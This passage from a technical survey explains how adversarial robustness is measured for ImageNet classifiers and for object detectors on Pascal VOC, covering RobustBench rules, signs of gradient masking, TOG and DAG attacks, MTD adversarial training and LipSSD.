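- The model must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Some defences first search for a cleaned-up version of the image, and computing a gradient through the whole search is very difficult or expensive.

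According to Croce and colleagues, defences that break these rules and have no proof of robustness often only make gradient attacks harder, so their high scores came from failed attacks. The rules also keep good defences that use randomness off the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they will lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests for such models appear.

### Signs of a weak attack

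An evaluator who follows the rules can still miss gradient masking, so they also have to look for signs that an attack is failing because of masking rather than because the classifier is robust.

One sign is that a black-box attack succeeds where white-box attacks fail. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. Croce and colleagues saw this sign with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and more than ten points of the drop came from the black-box Square Attack, which ran after the gradient attacks. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times rather than running it once, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints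 a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

A transfer attack that beats the white-box attacks is equally suspicious. One entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table is an existing robust model with an added neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, the combined model had a robust accuracy of 71.28%, compared with 66.58% for the original. Perturbations computed on the original model then lowered the combined model's accuracy to 64.20%, which erased the apparent gain. The extra block had made the model harder to attack directly.

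The evaluator can also vary the attack's strength. If robust accuracy keeps falling as the number of steps or restarts grows, the attack hasn't converged and the current score is too high. Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against both the budget and the number of steps or queries, because they found that the ranking of two defences can change along either curve. Accuracy should never rise with the budget, since every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

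Running an attack with a very large budget is a way to check that it works. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey image. The model then predicts the same class for all of them, which is correct for about one ImageNet image in a thousand. An attack that leaves accuracy at 20% with this budget is therefore broken.

None of these checks proves that an attack is strong enough. Croce and colleagues cite Tramèr and others, who broke several defences that the developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Developers also have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for a better attack, so the RobustBench team runs AutoAttack itself on submitted models. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the developers had reported 58% accuracy under attack, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.42%.

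RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for a model, next to the AutoAttack score. The difference between the two can change the ranking, as it did for MeanSparse, a method by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024). MeanSparse adds an operator before each activation function of an adversarially trained network. If a feature's value is close to its average over the training set, the operator replaces it with that average. This blocks small variations, and it also makes the operator's gradient zero in that range. The gradient isn't zero everywhere, so the model satisfies RobustBench's rules.

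On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, MeanSparse seemed to improve three strong models. When evaluators combined APGD with BPDA, all three scores fell below those of the original models (robust accuracy in percent, ℓ∞ 8/255):

| Dataset and original model | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
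| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate table for that dataset. On CIFAR-10, neither MeanSparse entry carries RobustBench's automatic warning that a result is potentially unreliable, even though a fairly simple adaptive attack exposed a problem. A gain of one or two points from a new component is weak evidence of better robustness until someone has attacked that component specifically.

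### The ImageNet standings

Version 1.1.1 of the RobustBench package lists 29 robust ImageNet classifiers and an ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison. The budget is ℓ∞ 4/255, and the newest entries date from 2024. RobustBench also distributes the models' weights, which other researchers reuse as backbones for detectors and segmentation models. These five entries show the range, in percent:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
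|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52 | 0.00 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (2020) | 64.02 | 34.96 | 45.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarially trained (2023) | 75.90 | 56.14 | 26.0 |
| MixedNUTS, two networks combined (2024) | 81.48 | 58.50 | 28.2 |
| Swin-L, top of the list | 78.62 | 59.68 | 24.1 |

The last column follows from the other two. Dong and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of originally correct images that the attack turns wrong, which is

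$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

For the robust ResNet-50, this gives (64.02 − 34.96)/64.02 = 45.4%. The formula is exact for AutoAttack because images the model misclassifies before the attack are still counted as wrong afterward. If an evaluator instead alters all images and measures accuracy again, some wrong answers become right by luck, and the formula gives too low a rate. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 36 models and 19 kinds of image change. Measuring accuracy again on all altered images underestimated the attack success rate by 3.1 points on average.

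Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank models differently. MixedNUTS has 2.4 points higher robust accuracy than ConvNeXt-B, but the attack also succeeds on a larger share of the images it originally gets right. This is possible because MixedNUTS has higher clean accuracy, and some of the extra images it gets right are probably difficult ones that are easy to attack. Someone who wants the most correct answers under attack would choose MixedNUTS. A paper that reports only one of the two measures should also give the clean accuracy, so that readers can calculate the other.

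In 2020, adversarial training raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy from zero to about 35% but lowered its clean accuracy by 12.5 points. The further rise in robust accuracy to almost 60% came partly from better training and partly from bigger networks. Swin-L has about 197 million parameters, nearly eight times as many as ResNet-50.

Small differences at the top of the list are not meaningful. The second entry, another Swin-L, has 59.56%, which is six fewer images out of 5,000 than the first. The choice of test images has a larger effect. Reznik and colleagues give 62.3% for the second Swin-L on a random sample of 1,000 validation images, and the gap of 2.7 points is within the sampling error for a sample of that size.

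The RobustBench leaderboard also omits the best published result in this group of studies. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-g/14, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters. Under AutoAttack with the same budget, and following RobustBench's protocol with 5,000 images, it reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy, for an attack success rate of 15.4%. The leaderboard's top entry is more than 11 points lower in robust accuracy.

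Adversarial training at this scale would normally take far too much computation, because every training step includes an attack. Wang, Li and colleagues reduced the computation by doing most of the training on 84 by 84 pixel images, with a weak attack of one or two steps. They then trained briefly at 224 and finally 336 pixels, with three attack steps. They trained mainly on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion web images. These images have captions instead of class labels, so the model learned to match each attacked image to its caption, using a fixed text encoder. Training took about 12 times as much computation as it did for the previous best model.

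Their smaller experiments suggest that model size and data have to grow together. With ImageNet's usual training set, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack only from 54.7% to 54.9%. With a longer run that added the full ImageNet collection of about 13 million images, the same change raised it from 58.3% to 60.5%. The 71.0% is thus a result of data, model size and computation together, and is weak evidence of whether ViT-g/14 is a more robust design than Swin-L.

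### Wrong labels and changed labels

Robust accuracy relies on each ImageNet label being correct for both the original photograph and every perturbed version within the budget.

If an image's original label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error. AutoAttack then records the image as a failure without attacking it, so the image provides no evidence about the model's robustness. A model that predicts the wrong label and keeps predicting it under attack is scored as correct. Even a perfect model would therefore have less than 100% accuracy, both clean and under attack. Its attack success rate would still be zero, because that rate excludes images the model gets "wrong" before the attack.

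Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, which implies about 17 among 5,000 images. That is nearly three times the six-image difference between the top two Swin-L models. Both models are tested against the same wrong labels, so much of the effect cancels in a comparison, but the errors could still account for a six-image lead. Labels probably cause problems for more than 17 images, because an image can have more than one correct answer. If a photograph of a dog on a sofa is labelled "sofa", the label is correct, yet an attack that changes the answer from "sofa" to the dog's breed counts as a success.

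Perturbations can also change what people see. Croce and colleagues assume that the budget is small enough to leave the true label intact, but this can fail at 8/255 on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a study that found that robust accuracy there levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people as well. This probably happens less often on ImageNet, where the budget is half as large and the images are much bigger, and current scores are still well below 90%.

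### What robust accuracy leaves out

A model that scores well under AutoAttack may still do poorly on images changed in other ways. RobustBench has a separate ImageNet table for common corruptions such as fog, blur and noise, which are not optimised against the model. In that table, the ordinary ResNet-50 averages 39.48% accuracy, while an adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50-2 from 2020 averages 36.09%. The adversarially trained model scores lower partly because it is less accurate even on clean images, at 68.64% compared with 76.72%.

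Zimmerli and colleagues tested such changes on a larger scale, using 36 ImageNet classifiers with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their "attacks", which had no perturbation budget and used no gradients, included random colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the photograph, corruptions and artistic renditions. The average attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

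Large models usually have large training sets, however, and a fit with both variables separates the two effects better:

$$\text{ASR} = -0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + 137.67$$

ASR is the attack success rate in percent. With model size held constant, ten times as much data lowers it by only half a percentage point. Data quality seems to matter more. DINOv2-G had the lowest rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million selected images, while two models trained on about 155 times as much web data had slightly higher rates.

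This does not necessarily contradict Wang, Li and colleagues' finding that more data helped a lot, because the studies measure different things. The 36 models were trained without attacked images, and Zimmerli and colleagues did not search for the worst perturbation of each photograph. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored zero under AutoAttack, which is a reason not to read DINOv2-G's 10.3% as resistance to a white-box attacker. Zimmerli and colleagues say that their trends still need to be tested with gradient-based attacks.

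Another objection to robust accuracy, from Wang, Luo and colleagues, is that it depends on a particular attack, norm and budget, and future attackers may use others. They propose a score that requires no attack. They compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image, which indicates where the model is sensitive to small changes, then extract edges from both the image and a map of this gradient. The score measures how well the two sets of edges match. The idea is that a robust model reacts mainly to the visible structure of an image and not to the scattered details that affect a fragile one.

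They tested the score on 38 models, including classifiers and models that answer questions about images. With ten unlabelled photographs, the score ranked 83.7% of model pairs in the same order as attack-based tests, where guessing would give 50%. When they shuffled the positions of the gradient values, agreement fell to 62.1%, so the spatial pattern carries information. Scoring 14 ImageNet classifiers took about 18 seconds.

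That speed makes the method attractive for choosing which models to attack first. It doesn't replace the attack, because it only ranks models and orders about one pair in six wrongly. Wang, Luo and colleagues validate their score by checking that it agrees with PGD and AutoAttack, so the experiment can't show that it detects weaknesses those attacks miss. They acknowledge having no general theory that connects the score to robustness.

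Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers separate categories where people do. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet models disagreed, for example with one model favouring "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty participants chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per picture. Each model matched the participants' choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

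The result near 50% is less striking than it sounds because the two models give opposite answers on every picture. Exactly one of them agrees with each participant, so their average agreement has to be 50%. One model could still have scored much higher than the others, and Reznik and colleagues show in a simulation that a model with human-like categories would have reached about 86%. None of the four models scored much higher than the rest.

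To avoid this problem, Reznik and colleagues ran a second test on the same pictures with 17 other robust models from RobustBench, none of which had been used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with participants significantly more often, but with only 17 models the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

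The pictures were not small perturbations of ImageNet photographs, so the disagreements don't mean the models' robust accuracy was wrong. Adversarial training constrains a model's predictions only in a small region around each training image. Outside those regions, a model with 60% robust accuracy can still classify as a lion something that nearly everyone would call a dog.

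## Measuring an object detector on Pascal VOC

An attack on an ImageNet classifier either changes its single answer for an image or fails, but an attack on a detector can corrupt its list of boxes in several ways. The evaluator therefore has to choose which part of the detector to attack and which kind of error to try to cause.

### From candidate boxes to a final list

Most of the studies on VOC use SSD, the single-shot detector. Its backbone extracts features from the image, and SSD uses them to evaluate many candidate boxes. One branch gives each candidate a score for every class, including "background", and another adjusts the box's coordinates. SSD then discards candidates whose confidence is below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) finally removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box of a class, deletes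 the boxes of that class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next most confident box.

Other detectors differ in the early steps. YOLOv3 also gives each candidate an objectness score, the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A region proposal network picks out areas that probably contain objects, then a second network classifies them and refines their boxes.

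The threshold and NMS either keep a box or delete it, which gives an attacker no useful gradient. Attacks therefore usually work on the scores and coordinates before these two steps:

| Attack | What it changes | Intended error |
|---|---|---|
| DAG | class scores of many proposals | wrong classes |
| PGD on the classification loss | class scores of the candidates | wrong class or "background" |
| PGD on the localisation loss | box coordinates | displaced boxes |
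| TOG-vanishing | objectness, or the background score | missing objects |
| TOG-fabrication | the same scores, in the opposite direction | invented objects |
| TOG-mislabelling | class scores, with the boxes kept in place | a chosen wrong class |

### DAG and PGD

DAG, the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, makes a two-stage detector misclassify its proposals. But the proposals depend on the image, so if the attacker fools only the original ones, the altered image may produce new proposals that the detector classifies correctly. Xie and colleagues solved this by attacking many more proposals. They raised the overlap limit in the region proposal network's own duplicate removal from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. Almost any box the detector might propose later is then only a few pixels away from one DAG has attacked.

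From these, DAG selects the proposals that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and give the object's class a confidence above 0.1. It randomly assigns each class a wrong class to replace it, and then lowers the loss

$$L=\sum_{n\in\mathcal{T}}\left[f_{l_n}(X,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(X,t_n)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of selected proposals that the detector still classifies correctly, $t_n$ is one of them, $l_n$ is its correct class and $l'_n$ the wrong one. The function $f$ gives the score of a class before the detector converts scores into probabilities. At each step, DAG scales the change so that no colour value moves by more than half a brightness level. It stops when no correct proposals remain, or after 150 steps. Two of the detectors needed 41 and 47 steps on average.

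DAG in this form has no perturbation budget and runs until it succeeds, though the root-mean-square change in Xie and colleagues' detection tests stayed below one brightness level. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* that it also can't be applied directly to a one-stage detector, which has no proposals. Papers that report "DAG" results for SSD must therefore have adapted the attack, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

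PGD can attack a detector without using proposals. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) noted that a detector's training loss is the sum of a classification loss and a localisation loss, and that most earlier attacks increase one or both. They ran PGD on each loss separately. Each attack damaged both class labels and box positions, because the two branches share a backbone. On an ordinary SSD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 brightness levels, the classification attack lowered mAP@50 from 72.1% to 1.5%, and the localisation attack to 0.0%.

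### TOG: making objects vanish, appear or change class

PGD on the training loss causes whatever errors are easiest to produce. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, wanted to choose the error. Their attacks (the name stands for targeted adversarial objectness gradient) share the update

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}^{*}(x_t,O^{*})\right)\right]$$

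This is PGD with a minus sign, because the attacker lowers a loss that measures the distance to a desired output $O^{*}$. For TOG-vanishing, $O^{*}$ is an empty list, and for TOG-mislabelling, it is the detector's original list of boxes with wrong labels. The attacker can give each box either its most likely wrong class or its least likely one. TOG-fabrication moves the output away from a target. In the *TOG* paper, it increases the full loss relative to the original detections. In their other paper, Chow and colleagues increase only the objectness loss relative to an empty list, which makes fabrication the reverse of vanishing. An evaluator who reports a "TOG-fabrication" score should specify the version.

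With ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, the attacks had these effects on VOC (mAP, in percent):

| Detector | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, most likely | Mislabelling, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| SSD300 | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |

All these scores are close to zero, but the detector's outputs are very different. It outputs almost no detections after a vanishing attack, and detections all over the picture after a fabrication attack.

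### How each error lowers mAP@50

Suppose a test set consists of one photograph of two people and a dog. The detector finds all three, with a confidence of 0.9 for the first person, 0.8 for the second and 0.7 for the dog. The average precision is 1 for both classes, so mAP@50 is 1. An attacker then causes one kind of error at a time:

| Error | AP, person | AP, dog | mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
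| First person's box vanishes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| First person's box shifts to an IoU of 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| First person becomes "dog", still at 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One invented "person" at 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Ten invented "persons" at 0.95 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| One invented "person" at 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the first person's box vanishes, the detector finds only half of the people, with perfect precision. A shifted box lowers the score more, because the detector still misses the person and the displaced box counts as a false detection ranked above the correct one. Precision is then only 1/2 when the detector finds the second person. A shift that leaves the IoU at 0.55 would not change the score. Changing the label lowers the score for two classes, because the person is missing from one list and a false dog detection ranks above the correct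 one in the other.

An invented box lowers the mAP only if it outranks a correct box of the same class. In this example, the attacker could add a thousand invented person boxes with a confidence of 0.60 without changing the mAP. On a full test set, these boxes would probably lower it somewhat, because the ranking covers all images and some correct person boxes in other images would have lower confidence.

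mAP also ignores the level of confidence as long as the order stays the same. If an attack divided every confidence by three, mAP would not change, provided the evaluator kept the low-scoring boxes. But a system that acts only on boxes above 0.5 would see nothing, since the highest confidence in the example would now be 0.3. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) therefore reads ordinary detectors at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5 and checks whether the attacked person is still found. This is closer to how people use detectors, but the result then depends on the threshold.

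An attack success rate could show which error occurred, but Chow and colleagues define it differently for each TOG attack. For vanishing, it is the share of originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack. For mislabelling, it is the share of those objects that keep their box and receive the chosen wrong label. For fabrication, it is the share of images in which the detector returns more boxes than before, so one extra box per image gives a rate of 100%, even if it is the harmless box in the last row of the table. The three rates can't be compared with each other, and none of them replaces mAP.

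### Adversarial training with two losses

Zhang and Wang also extended adversarial training to detectors. A simple approach is to attack the sum of the two losses during training, but they found that the gradients of the two losses often point in different directions. Their method, which they call MTD, keeps the attacks separate:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\bar{x}\,\in\,\mathcal{S}_{\text{cls}}\cup\mathcal{S}_{\text{loc}}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\bar{x}),\{y_k,b_k\}\big)$$

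Here $\mathcal{S}_{\text{cls}}$ contains the altered images that maximise the classification loss within the budget, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{loc}}$ contains those that maximise the localisation loss, and $y_k$ and $b_k$ are the true classes and boxes. For each training image, the algorithm takes one FGSM step on the classification loss and a separate one on the localisation loss. It then trains the detector on whichever altered image has the higher total loss.

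Zhang and Wang compared MTD with training on only one of the two attacks and with training on the combined loss. The table gives mAP@50 on VOC with a budget of 8 brightness levels. RAP is an earlier attack that lowers objectness and displaces boxes.

| Training | Clean | Classification PGD | Localisation PGD | DAG | RAP | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
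| Classification attack only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 | 21.8 |
| Localisation attack only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 | 17.2 |
| Combined loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 18.3 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 | 28.5 |

MTD has the highest worst-case score but loses 24 points of clean mAP. The results depend heavily on the attack. Testing with RAP alone would suggest that the MTD detector keeps 94% of its clean mAP, but under DAG it keeps 59%. The attack can also change the models' ranking. The detector trained on localisation attacks beats the one trained on classification attacks under classification PGD (23.7% to 21.8%) but scores almost 11 points lower under DAG.

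Later work changed both parts of the method. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) found that adversarially trained detectors still place boxes fairly well under attack but often get the class wrong. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) splits the loss by object and limits each object's share so that none dominates the attack.

### LipSSD: limiting the detector's sensitivity

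Adversarial training prepares a detector for particular attacks. In *LipSSD* (2026), Lébé, Prudent and colleagues tried to make the network less sensitive to any small change. A function $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every input $x$ and every change δ. In a network, the constants of successive layers multiply to give an upper bound. Ten layers with a constant of 2 can magnify a perturbation up to 1,024 times, while ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot magnify it at all.

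LipSSD replaces the convolutions in SSD's backbone and classification branch with versions whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and changes the activation functions and most of the pooling layers to match. The branch that computes box coordinates remains unconstrained, because it is unclear how well networks with this constraint can predict continuous values. LipSSD therefore gives no guarantee about the final boxes, and Lébé and colleagues test it with attacks, as they would any other detector. They also built SLipSSD, which rescales the convolutions' outputs to loosen the constraint and improve clean accuracy.

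They followed the usual "07+12" protocol, in which developers train on the combined training and validation images of VOC 2007 and 2012, about 16,000 in all, and test on the 2007 test set. They resized the images to 300 by 300 pixels. The ℓ2 budget was 3, a root-mean-square change of 1.5 brightness levels. PGD ran for 40 steps, DAG for 100 and the TOG attacks for 50. The scores are mAP@50 in percent:

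| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| Classification PGD | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| Localisation PGD | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| TOG-fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| TOG-vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| TOG-mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

The choice of attack hardly matters for the ordinary SSD, which fails under all of them, but it matters a great deal for SLipSSD, which keeps 61% of its clean mAP under mislabelling and 11% under DAG. Mislabelling may be weaker because it aims for one wrong class and tries to keep the boxes in place. An attacker can choose the most effective attack, so the fairest single figures are 7.0% for SLipSSD and 16.6% for LipSSD. Even these are upper bounds. All six attacks use gradients, so a black-box attack would be a useful check, as it is for classifiers.

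The gain in robustness lowers clean mAP by 13.6 points for SLipSSD and 22.1 for LipSSD. Lébé and colleagues can adjust this trade-off with a temperature parameter in the classification loss, and lowering it makes the detector more robust but less accurate. The constraint also prevents developers from starting with an ordinary pretrained backbone, which may account for part of the drop in clean accuracy. Training takes about twice as long, but the finished detector runs at normal speed.

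### Attacks that the detector did not see in training

Lébé and colleagues then combined both defences by training SLipSSD with MTD. The training attacks were PGD on the classification and localisation losses, so DAG and the three TOG attacks were new to the detector. They raised the test budget to 5, because the adversarially trained models were more robust:

| Attack | SSD | SSD with MTD | SLipSSD | SLipSSD with MTD |
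|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Classification PGD | 0.8 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Localisation PGD | 1.7 | 33.3 | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 15.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| TOG-fabrication | 0.7 | 32.6 | 8.3 | 36.2 |
| TOG-vanishing | 0.9 | 33.1 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| TOG-mislabelling | 0.5 | 38.4 | 13.6 | 53.7 |

SLipSSD with MTD scores 3.6 and 1.4 points lower than SSD with MTD on the two attacks used in training. It scores higher on the four unseen attacks, by 1.6 points under vanishing, 3.6 under fabrication, 5.2 under DAG and 15.3 under mislabelling. Lébé and colleagues conclude that the Lipschitz constraint helps adversarial training carry over to new attacks.

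The table supports this for these four attacks, but the largest gain is against the weakest one. SSD with MTD has a slightly better worst result than SLipSSD, at 15.1% against 13.2%. A white-box attacker would use PGD on the classification loss against SLipSSD. SLipSSD's advantage on unseen attacks matters more if the attacker's method is unknown and may not be the best one. In tests with semi-transparent masks over stop signs, *AdROD* (2026) also found that adversarially trained detectors become less robust when attacks differ from those in training.

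Using batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales features during training, seems a minor design choice, but it mattered more here than the Lipschitz constraint. Lébé and colleagues also trained an SSD with MTD that kept these layers, as in Zhang and Wang's original. Its clean mAP was 46.6% and its worst result 7.5%, compared with 64.1% and 15.1% for the version without them. A new defence can look very good if its developers compare it with a poorly tuned older one.

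### Results on KITTI and LARD

VOC results may not hold for other images. Lébé and colleagues repeated the experiment on KITTI, a set of street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and on LARD, which contains simulated views of runways from approaching aircraft. They used 1024 by 1024 pixel images and an ℓ2 budget of 1. To save computation, they attacked only 1,000 of LARD's roughly 52,000 test images. The ranges cover all six attacks on KITTI and four on LARD:

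| Model | KITTI, clean | KITTI, attacked | LARD, clean | LARD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8 | 20.9–34.8 | 95.1 | 1.6–16.0 |
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8–76.3 | 95.4 | 15.4–34.8 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3–76.4 | 94.8 | 20.3–47.7 |

The large loss of clean accuracy on VOC almost disappears on KITTI and LARD, where LipSSD loses 3.0 and 0.3 points respectively and SLipSSD loses nothing. Someone who had seen only the VOC results might have rejected a defence that loses very little accuracy on these other tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that VOC has twenty classes, while KITTI has three and LARD has one. The detector matters too, because a constrained version of FCOS, another one-stage detector, loses 7.7 points on LARD.

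The KITTI scores under attack are harder to compare with those on VOC. At KITTI's image size, an ℓ2 budget of 1 is a root-mean-square change of 0.14 brightness levels, about a tenth of the change allowed in the first VOC test. The high KITTI scores are therefore not evidence that street scenes are easier to defend. When Lébé and colleagues raised the KITTI budget to 3, LipSSD's score under localisation PGD fell from 70.4% to 48.9%, and the ordinary SSD's fell from 27.5% to 7.0%.

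KITTI and LARD can be compared more directly with each other, since the image size and budget are the same. The ordinary SSD has a much higher clean score on LARD than on KITTI, but it nearly fails on LARD under attacks that leave it with at least 20.9% on KITTI. LARD images usually contain one very small runway, and an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the whole perturbation around it. This may explain the difference, though it is only a guess. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also found small objects more vulnerable on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a larger detection dataset with 80 classes. When perturbations computed on some detectors were tried on others, older detectors lost considerably more of their mAP on small objects than on larger ones.

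### Why detection has no AutoAttack

AutoAttack is still the standard test for classifiers, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, but object detection has no agreed equivalent. Lébé and colleagues had to assemble their own six attacks in 2026, and the benchmark *SemSegBench & DetecBench* offers FGSM, PGD and an attack closely related to PGD, none of which was designed for detectors.

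mAP is part of the difficulty. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all of its attacks fail, which works because a classifier gets each image either right or wrong. mAP ranks the boxes from all images together, so the harm done by a false box in one image depends on the confidence of correct boxes in others, and there is no simple rule for picking the worst perturbation for each image. Papers instead report one mAP per attack, and even the lowest can greatly overstate robustness. Suppose one attack makes a detector miss every object in half of the images, and another does so in the other half. If the detector was perfect before the attacks, each one leaves it with an mAP of about 50%, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image reduces it to zero.

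Detectors also differ more in structure than classifiers do. An attack on region proposals doesn't work on SSD, and an attack on objectness has to target the background score if the detector has no separate objectness score. Attacks also differ in their goals, so a fabrication attack may succeed completely without lowering mAP much.

In a 2025 journal survey, Nguyen and colleagues found that published results were not comparable. Papers used different detectors, data subsets and definitions of success, and some allowed the attacker thousands of steps. Many released no code, or code that no longer ran. Nguyen and colleagues were able to test five attacks under common conditions, with ten steps and, except for patches, an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. They left out the fooling rate, a popular measure, because every paper defined it differently, and they called for standard evaluation protocols. *Revisiting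 Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a similar lack of common tests for defences against adversarial patches.

In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the untargeted version of TOG did the most damage, lowering YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 52.8% to 21.7%. In Chow and colleagues' own test, the same attack had lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 54.16% to 3.52%, with the same number of steps and a slightly smaller perturbation budget. Nguyen and colleagues had rewritten the attack for different software and used different pretrained weights, and they warn that their results may differ from the originals. The two final scores are 18 points apart, a bigger difference than many of the gains papers report for new defences. A standard test for detectors would need a shared, tested implementation as well as a list of attacks.

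In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe DETR, a transformer-based detector, as relatively robust to an attack called EBAD, which reduced its mAP by only 8.01% in a white-box test. But perturbations computed on a different detector, RetinaNet, reduced it by 8.81%. As with classifiers, it is a warning sign when a transferred attack does more damage than a white-box one, and EBAD was probably a poor white-box attack on DETR. Its developers designed it for black-box use, and in several tests ten steps did less damage than one.

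### Why researchers still use VOC

COCO has four times as many classes as VOC and about seven times as many training images. VOC's smaller size is an advantage for adversarial training, which computes an attack for every training image. The 2007 edition's public test labels also help, since Zhang and Wang needed labels to compute their attacks. Lébé and colleagues chose VOC because it was a well-established setting in which others had tested defences, a reason that grows stronger with each new paper that does the same. They chose SSD partly for the same reason.

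Results under attack differ more between VOC and COCO for defended detectors than for undefended ones. Chow and colleagues tested undefended detectors, and nearly all scores under attack were close to zero on both datasets. They considered the results so similar that they printed only one COCO result. Under RAP with a budget of 8, Zhang and Wang's defended detector, an SSD with MTD, fell from 48.0 to 44.9 points on VOC and from 27.8 to 16.5 on COCO.

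Some VOC studies have also adopted COCO's stricter score, which averages average precision over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A box with an IoU of 0.67 counts as correct at only four of these thresholds, while under mAP@50 it counts fully. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) reports the COCO score and uses TOG attacks on VOC to test whether a detector can recognise that an image has been altered. Its ordinary Faster R-CNN scores 41.0% on unaltered VOC images, while Chow and colleagues' scores 67.37% under the VOC rule. Most of that gap probably comes from the scoring, so readers should check which rule each paper uses before comparing detectors.

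## Attacking a segmentation model on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes

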